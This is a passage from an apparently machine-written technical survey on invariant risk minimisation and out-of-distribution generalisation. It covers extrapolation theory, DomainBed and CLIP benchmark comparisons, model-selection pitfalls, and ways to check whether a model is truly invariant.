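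Since $Z$ is hidden, an encoder has to recover it first. Saengkyongam and colleagues require the encoder to be invertible on the observations and the mean of its output to be a linear function of the action. They prove that, under regularity conditions, these requirements determine $Z$ up to an invertible linear map and a shift. A curved encoding would violate the linearity requirement, because averaging over the noise does not make it straight. If $V$ is standard normal, the average of $\sin(a+V)$ is about $0.61\sin a$, which is still curved. A second theorem shows that recovering $Z$ to this degree is enough to predict the effect of every action if $\ell$ is smooth and the tried actions fill a convex region.

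One of their test functions is $\ell(z) = -2z + 10\sin z$. With $M_0 = 1$ and standard normal $V$, the average label is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a+V)] = -2a + 6.07\,\sin a.$$

If training covers actions between $-1.2$ and $1.2$, extending the curve in a straight line from its edge predicts 3.6 at $a = 3$, but the correct value is $-5.1$. The method can find the correct value because the noise sometimes puts $Z$ far outside the range of the actions. For uniformly distributed actions, about 0.6% of the training examples have $Z > 3$, and these provide information about the shape of $\ell$ there.

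The actions are new, but the hidden values they produce already lie in the training support, so the result does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Christiansen and colleagues. A finite sample limits how far the method can extrapolate. For example, an action of 10 requires values of $\ell$ near $z = 10$, which no realistic data set would contain. In simulations with 10,000 examples, Saengkyongam and colleagues obtained nearly perfect predictions with the range above and worse ones with narrower ranges, while a neural network that regressed $Y$ on $A$ failed outside the range. They did not test the method on real data.

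*Engression* (2023) uses the same mechanism for ordinary regression. It replaces the usual model $Y = g(X) + \eta$ with $Y = g(X + \eta)$. The noise is added before the non-linear function $g$ is applied, so the training data reveal some values of $g$ at points outside the range of $X$. *ANGLE* (2026) extends the idea to labels that are angles.

Unlike the conditions for IRM, these require that the tried actions fill a region and that there be at least as many action variables as hidden variables, so a list of three hospitals does not qualify. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) works with a finite list of interventions, each described by a known vector. Once the data identify the hidden representation, the effect of a new intervention is determined if its difference from a reference intervention is a linear combination of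 such differences in the training data. For example, if two drugs shift the hidden variables additively, experiments with each drug alone and with neither would determine the effect of both together. Additive shifts are needed for the proof of extrapolation but not for identifying the representation.

In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) assume that one or a few unlabelled inputs from outside the support of the training data are available, and adapt the model to them. Their conditions involve the smoothness of the surface on which the data lie and the kind of shift. IRM is trained without such inputs.

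### Extrapolation as an online game

The authors of the 2020 failure theorem used "extrapolation" in another sense a year later. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, combine the training distributions $p^e$ with weights that add up to 1:

$$p^\lambda = \sum_e \lambda_e\, p^e.$$

*Interpolation* mixes the training environments using non-negative weights. *Extrapolation* also allows weights down to $-\alpha$, as Krueger and colleagues did when they proposed REx. Neither assigns probability to an input that is absent from all training environments, because a weighted sum of zeros is zero. The game therefore covers only changes in how often known cases occur.

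In each of $T$ rounds, a player chooses the parameters $\beta_t$ of a predictor, and an adversary then chooses the weights, which determine the round's risk function $f_t$. The player wants a small *regret*,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\beta_t) - \min_{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\beta),$$

which compares the total loss with that of the best single predictor in hindsight. All the environments' risks must be strongly convex in the parameters, which holds for least-squares regression with non-degenerate inputs but not for neural networks in general.

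For interpolation, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the adversary can force regret of order $\log T$, even though the player knows every training environment in advance. They also prove that ERM on all environments seen so far achieves this rate, so ERM is optimal in this sense.

Low regret implies little about the loss in the next environment. Suppose the risk is $(\beta-1)^2$ in one environment and $(\beta+1)^2$ in another, where $\beta$ is the weight on a feature that helps in the first and misleads in the second. After 90 rounds of the first environment, ERM gives $\beta = 1$. If the second environment appears next, ERM has a loss of 4, whereas ignoring the feature ($\beta = 0$) would have given a loss of 1. Yet ERM's regret rises by only 0.04, because the best single predictor for all 91 rounds, $\beta \approx 0.98$, has almost the same loss as ERM in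 the last round. Low regret is therefore useful to someone who meets many environments and can retrain after each, but offers little to a hospital that needs the first prediction to be right.

The game becomes much harder with negative weights, because subtracting one convex risk from another can give a non-convex function. No algorithm can guarantee that the average regret goes to zero against an adversary who reacts to the player's choices. If the adversary has to fix all choices in advance, guaranteeing this is NP-hard, and the regret is at least of order $\sqrt T$. A version of ERM with random noise added to the objective achieves the $\sqrt T$ rate, given a subroutine that solves the non-convex problem.

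Part of this difficulty may come from the definition. In the proof for the reacting adversary, the combined risk is $(\tfrac12+\alpha)\beta^2 - \alpha\beta^4$, which becomes negative for large $\beta$, although no real environment has a negative squared error. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that negative weights need not give a probability distribution, and they leave open which model of extrapolation is most useful.

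### What it means to cover the space

The 2020 paper argued that ERM or distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) can replace IRM once the training environments cover the space of possible environments. Whether this is true depends on what those environments cover.

The training environments have to cover the relations between the environmental features and the label, including reversed ones, and not just the features' *values*. In the Gaussian model, $z_e$ can take any value in every environment, but its relation to the label changes. The table gives the accuracy of several methods with unlimited data, in environments where $z_e$ has mean $3$ or $-3$. The example has one invariant feature with $\mu_c = 1$, one environmental feature, unit variances and balanced labels.

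| Training environments | Method | Mean 3 | Mean $-3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine with mean 3, one with mean $-3$ | ERM, flexible classifier | 98% | 46% |
| nine with mean 3, one with mean $-3$ | DRO | 84% | 84% |
| means 1 and 3 | DRO | 99.8% | 8% |
| means 1 and 3 | IRM, linear featurizer | 84% | 84% |

The first two rows support the argument for DRO but not for ERM. The reversed relation is present in training, but ERM gives it little weight because it is rare. DRO has to do well in both environments, so it does not use $z_e$.

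The last two rows contradict the other half of the argument, that IRM offers no protection without coverage. No training environment resembles the reversed one, so DRO uses $z_e$ and fails. IRM succeeds without coverage because two environments with different means are enough to exclude $z_e$ when the featurizer and the observation map are linear and the variances are equal. The argument is more convincing for an unrestricted non-linear featurizer, since no finite set of Gaussian environments excludes every misleading feature.

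The training data must also cover the values of the *invariant* features, which Toyota and Fukumizu state as their coverage condition on $X_1$. If $z_c$ stays between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ in training, ERM, DRO and IRM cannot distinguish the sine from a function that matches it on that interval but differs at $2\pi$, however varied the backgrounds are. Similarly, scans from more hospitals may teach a model to ignore the scanner, but not how a disease looks in patients older than any in the training data.

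## What trained networks show

A low benchmark score alone is weak evidence that a network fails for the reasons given in the theorems. The network may rely on environmental features, but it may also be poorly tuned, its optimisation may have failed, or the test pictures may be harder. The most informative experiments change one of these factors at a time.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four inventors of IRM, ran the best-known comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a test suite for *domain generalisation*, the task of predicting in an environment from which the learner has no data. DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST consist of altered digits. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the environments are styles, such as photographs and sketches. In VLCS they are four collections of photographs,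 and in TerraIncognita they are wildlife cameras at different locations.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine algorithms, including ERM and IRM, in the same way. They used each environment in turn as the test environment and gave each algorithm 20 random settings of its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. Except on the digits, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training pictures.

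Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. The first takes the network with the highest accuracy on unused examples from the training environments. The second holds out each training environment in turn and takes the settings that do best on the held-out ones. The third, the *oracle*, uses data from the test environment. They do not consider the oracle a valid way to benchmark, and limited it to one test-environment evaluation per setting.

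| Selection rule | Method | Colored MNIST | DomainNet | Mean of the other five | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | ERM | 52.0% | 41.2% | 75.2% | 67.0% |
| | IRM | 51.8% | 35.7% | 75.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave one environment out | ERM | 34.2% | 40.8% | 74.3% | 63.8% |
| | IRM | 36.3% | 35.3% | 73.7% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | ERM | 58.5% | 41.6% | 76.6% | 68.9% |
| | IRM | 70.2% | 36.0% | 75.5% | 69.2% |

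Under the first rule, IRM scores one point below ERM, almost entirely because of DomainNet. IRM's small lead under the oracle comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scores 18 points higher than under the first rule. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule, though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not claim that none ever could.

On Colored MNIST, a method that works can score badly because of the rule used to select its hyperparameters. In the usual version of the problem, colour alone predicts 85% of the training labels and shape at most 75%. A rule that selects for accuracy in the training environments therefore picks a network that uses colour, even if one of the 20 settings has produced a network that ignores it. Holding out one training environment for selection does not help either, because there are only two and IRM needs at least two to compare. Gulrajani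 and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm without its own rule for choosing hyperparameters is incomplete.

### Newer comparisons and pretrained models

Many later papers copy IRM scores instead of running IRM again. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists averages of 63.3% for ERM and 61.6% for IRM over the five datasets without digits, again with the largest gap on DomainNet (40.9% against 33.9%). *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists the same PACS scores as that table, 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM, and credits them to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Agreement between such tables is therefore not independent confirmation. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cites DomainBed for the finding that well-tuned ERM matches or beats prominent alternatives.

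*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran IB-IRM, a close relative of IRM that adds the information bottleneck of Ahuja and colleagues to the IRM penalty. IB-IRM scored 58.1% on Office-Home and 42.8% on TerraIncognita, while ERM scored 67.1% and 49.0%. The bottleneck without the IRM penalty reached 65.6% and 50.3%, so adding the penalty lowered the score by 7.5 points on each dataset. But Ahuja and colleagues had reported 54.1% for IB-IRM on TerraIncognita, 11 points more than the rerun. Evidently, the way a method is run can affect its score more than the choice of method.

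Current work mostly starts from much larger pretrained models. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of CLIP with a range of methods on the five DomainBed datasets without digits. CLIP learns to match pictures with text from hundreds of millions of captioned images. The team took each method's hyperparameters from its inventors, so the methods were not tuned equally.

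Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely CLIP matched each test picture with the name of its correct class. They discarded pictures with extreme scores, which often had wrong labels or contained the answer as text, and split the rest into well matched and poorly matched groups.

| Model | All pictures | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
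| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL (matches feature covariances) | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood (stays close to the pretrained model) | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the test environment as well | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Fine-tuning with ERM made the model worse. CLIPood, the best single method, did well mainly on pictures that CLIP already matched to their labels. Poorly matched pictures were harder for every model, but CLIPood lost 28 points on them, compared with only 15 for the model with access to the test environment. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretrained features more than they learn new general ones. CORAL, which is meant to make features similar across environments, did not improve on ERM.

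*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gives the classifier information about the environment, such as the phrase "a pencil sketch", instead of seeking invariance. With features from CLIP and from the DINO family of image models, this usually beat ERM on pooled data, but the gain was marginal for the largest models. Average accuracy on PACS reached 98.6% in the best case, so the dataset can hardly separate good methods from bad ones any more.

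These comparisons support the view that improving pretraining and carefully preserving it have raised scores far more than invariance penalties have. None of them tests IRM itself on a large pretrained model with equal tuning, so they don't show whether IRM would help such a model when an environmental feature misleads it.

### Where IRM helps

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) examines how people train and test IRM. Most earlier work on Colored MNIST computed each training step from all 50,000 pictures, which removes the random variation that can help training escape a poor local minimum. With batches of about 1,000 pictures, the accuracy of IRMv1 rose from 67.1% to 68.3%, and the average over seven variants of IRM rose from 67.0% to 68.4%. These gains are consistent but small, and both figures remain below the 73.4% that ERM reaches on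 uncoloured digits.

Their second change was to test in 19 environments, in which the share of pictures whose colour disagrees with the label ranges from 5% to 95%. Earlier work usually tested only at 90% disagreement, which can mislead because a classifier that always predicts the opposite of what the colour suggests would be right 90% of the time. At 90% disagreement, IRMv1 ranked below two later variants, IRM-Game and Fishr, but it ranked above both when disagreement was less than 40% and had the best average of the three.

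Zhang and colleagues also report the gap between the best and worst environments. The table shows their results for ERM and IRMv1 with small batches.

| Dataset | ERM: average | ERM: gap | IRMv1: average | IRMv1: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 49.2% | 90.7 | 68.3% | 2.0 |
| Coloured objects | 41.1% | 86.4 | 64.4% | 4.2 |
| Objects joined to digits | 40.4% | 85.5 | 61.5% | 7.2 |
| CelebA (smiling, with hair colour as the environmental feature) | 72.4% | 10.7 | 72.5% | 10.2 |
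| VLCS | 63.2% | 12.4 | 62.7% | 12.7 |
| PACS | 70.0% | 14.3 | 68.9% | 15.0 |

On Colored MNIST, a classifier that followed colour alone would have an average of 50% and a gap of 90 points, almost exactly the figures for ERM. IRMv1 removes most of this dependence there and in the other two artificial datasets. In the last three rows, ERM starts with a much smaller gap, and IRMv1 barely changes it. These runs used small batches too, so large batches cannot explain why IRM fails to beat ERM on PACS and VLCS. More likely, these datasets contain little of the problem that IRM addresses. Part of the remaining gap may be because some environments, such as sketches, are harder to classify.

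Network size also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the IRM variants lost accuracy on Colored MNIST when the hidden layers had more than the usual 390 units. This fits the theory that networks able to interpolate their training data can avoid the penalty, but the experiment varied only network size and did not test that explanation.

### Constraints that do not fit the shift

A method may also fail because it enforces the wrong kind of invariance. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, classify shifts by how an attribute such as colour comes to be related to the label. If the label influences the colour, shape is independent of colour within each class but not overall. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, for example, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 90%, so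 shape and colour agree in 70% of the pictures, not the 50% expected if they were independent. A method that forces the features to be independent of colour overall would have to discard information about shape.

The opposite holds if a hidden common cause influences both label and colour. Shape and colour are then independent overall but dependent within a class, because when the shape does not explain the label, the label is evidence of the hidden cause, which also influences colour. Enforcing independence within classes therefore discards useful information. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint is right for all the types of shift they consider.

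The experiments use digits whose colour, rotation or both change between environments. The proposed method, CACM, chooses its constraint according to the type of shift.

| Method | Colour shift | Rotation shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

IRM improves on ERM when colour changes, but not when only rotation changes. Its accuracy under the colour shift is 50.0%, the same as always predicting one label, so it may have avoided colour without learning shape, though accuracy alone cannot confirm this. CACM has an advantage in this comparison because it receives the recorded attributes and the type of their relation to the label. The user has to supply that type, since in general it cannot be inferred from the data.

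Risk-equality penalties such as REx have another weakness when the distribution of the *invariant* features changes between environments. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hospitals with different proportions of smokers. Suppose, for illustration, that the correct predictor is wrong for 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers everywhere. If smokers make up 20% of patients in one hospital and 60% in another, its error rates are 14% and 22%. REx penalises this difference even though the predictor uses only invariant features, and it may prefer a predictor that uses environmental features to even out the errors.

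The remedy is to weight the patients so that the mix of invariant features matches. If each patient's weight is the share of that patient's group in the *other* hospital, smokers contribute $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ in the first hospital and $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ in the second. Non-smokers contribute 0.32 in both. The weighted risk of the correct predictor is then

$$0.12 \times 0.3 + 0.32 \times 0.1 = 0.068$$

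in each hospital, and the penalty disappears. For linear regression, Wong and colleagues prove that equal weighted risks exclude all environmental features, provided that there are more environments than environmental dimensions and the environments are in general position. The weights depend on the invariant features, which nobody knows in advance, so in practice their algorithm has to estimate weights and predictor in alternation. They find that IRM suffers from this kind of shift too, but only through needing more data.

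### The features or the last layer

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who proved the 2020 failure theorem, later asked which part of the network is at fault. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022), they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training environments and then froze its features. They refitted only the last linear layer, using labelled data from both the training and test environments, and measured accuracy on other examples from the test environment.

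This refitting raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points over the best existing methods. The result was usually close to the accuracy from training the whole network on all environments, although a gap of about 5 points remained on a few. Refitting on features from before the fine-tuning did not reliably give good results, so the large number of features alone does not explain the gain. ERM had learned features that could support a good linear classifier for the new environment.

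This is evidence against the view that ERM networks fail to learn the relevant features. It does not show that those features are invariant, since the refitted layer may use environmental features in whatever way suits the test environment. It also gives no way to find the right layer without labels from that environment. If the frozen features are linear in the hidden variables, the linear theory applies to the last layer, including its lower bound. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its final layer, while these benchmarks offer three to five training environments.

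Rosenfeld and colleagues also compared methods that train only the last layer, using the same frozen features and no access to the test environment. The table gives averages over test environments.

| Method for the last layer | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0% | 83.9% | 77.9% | 40.1% |
| ERM with equal weight per environment | 67.0% | 84.0% | 78.1% | 41.9% |
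| IRM | 67.0% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 42.0% |
| DARE | 69.2% | 84.9% | 77.7% | 42.4% |

On DomainNet, IRM was more than five points behind ERM in DomainBed but is about two points ahead in the experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues. The two studies searched different numbers of settings, so their scores are not comparable, but the reversal suggests that much of IRM's deficit arose in training the deep network. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose that IRM may learn worse features or may be harder to optimise, and their experiment does not separate these explanations.

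They also write that earlier methods "consistently outperform ERM" on frozen features, which is too strong for VLCS. Even where IRM does better than ERM, it scores nearly the same as ERM with equal weight per environment. The IRM objective also weights environments equally, so its gain may come from that weighting rather than from the invariance penalty.

DARE, their own method, aligns the environments rather than looking for invariant features. It rescales each environment's features to be uncorrelated with unit variance, then requires that each environment's average features have no effect on the prediction. In a new environment, it uses the average of the training rescalings. DARE had the highest average on three of the four datasets, which suggests that aligning environments can be more useful than discarding what differs between them.

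### What a low score cannot confirm

A poor benchmark score for IRM does not confirm any particular theorem, including the 2020 failure theorem. Theorem 6.1 shows that a predictor with a tiny penalty can behave like ERM far from the training data. Finding such a predictor in practice would require measuring a trained network's penalty and then tracking its use of environmental features as the environments move away from the training data, which none of the experiments above does.

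Even a perfect version of IRM might not beat ERM on most DomainBed datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels, which would leave the IRM constraint little to remove. They also question why a network trained only on photographs should be expected to recognise cartoons, which is a problem of unfamiliar inputs.

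The evidence favours different explanations for different datasets. On Colored MNIST, IRM can largely ignore colour, and it failed in DomainBed under the ordinary rules because of model selection. On DomainNet, the results with frozen features suggest that the problem lies in training the deep network. On PACS and VLCS, the most likely explanation is that the environments give IRM little to correct. These explanations are compatible with the theorems but do not depend on them.

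### Checking a model that someone calls invariant

An IRM model may have a penalty close to zero because the network has memorised the data, because it predicts a constant, or because its errors cancel, as in the example of Kamath and colleagues. A better check than the penalty is to freeze the features, fit a separate flexible classifier in each environment on fresh data, and compare these classifiers with the shared one. This would expose the predictor in that example. One should also compare the model's accuracy with that of a constant prediction.

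When the penalty is measured on fresh data, sampling noise makes the squared gradient positive on average even if the true gradient is zero. Multiplying the gradients from two separate samples removes this bias. But neither check tests how the model behaves on inputs that the available environments almost never produce, so the ball predictor of the 2020 theorem would pass both.

Tuning is a second source of false confidence. The 18 points that IRM gained on Colored MNIST came from choosing its settings with test data. Researchers can check for this problem by holding out several environments until every choice is final, including when to stop training. They can then report the result for each held-out environment, the worst result, and the drop from the tuning environments. A large drop reveals the problem. A good result shows only that the model works in environments like those held out.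 The reversed-colour classifier shows that a single held-out environment can favour the wrong model.

Checking whether there are enough environments for the hidden dimensions is harder. One test is to add environments one at a time and measure how far the class averages of the features move in directions that earlier environments did not show. If each added environment reveals a large movement in a new direction, there are too few environments. If these movements shrink to almost nothing, that suggests there are enough, but a later environment may still differ in a new direction, since three environments, for example, can reveal at most two directions of difference per class.

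The number of varying directions can also overstate the difficulty. For DARE, Rosenfeld and colleagues bound the excess risk when there are fewer environments than varying directions. Their bound depends on the *effective rank*, which is the total variance of the environment means divided by the variance in their most variable direction. If one direction has variance 100 and 99 others have variance close to 1, the effective rank is only about 2. The bound then shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{2/E}$, where $E$ is the number of environments, apart from other factors. One of these factors has the smallest gap between consecutive variances in its denominator. As printed, the variances include the zero variances of the invariant directions, so with two or more such directions the gap is zero and the bound is uninformative. Presumably only the directions that vary should count.

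Finally, the environment labels may not correspond to what changes. If two hospitals use the same mix of scanners, treating each hospital as an environment does not make the IRM penalty discourage reliance on the scanner. This can be checked by regrouping the same data by other recorded variables, such as scanner, date or age group, and comparing the classifiers again. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, points out that conditions often change continuously, as daylight does, so any division into a few environments is artificial. He uses the order in which the data arrived instead of environment labels.

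His detector tracks the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the data all come from one unchanging distribution. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital ever exceeds 100 is at most 1%. In one example, a robot learns from demonstrations in which the colour of the table changes slightly in stages. The detector reacted strongly to the features of an ERM network once the colour changed, which showed that the network had encoded the colour. One can run such a detector on the features of a supposedly invariant model, separately for each class.

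An alarm does not prove that the model will fail, because the distribution of the invariant features can change too, as with the smokers. The absence of an alarm proves even less, because the detector needs the data in its original order, which many datasets have lost through shuffling. Also, neither the detector nor any regrouping of the data can reveal a dependence on something that stayed the same throughout data collection.
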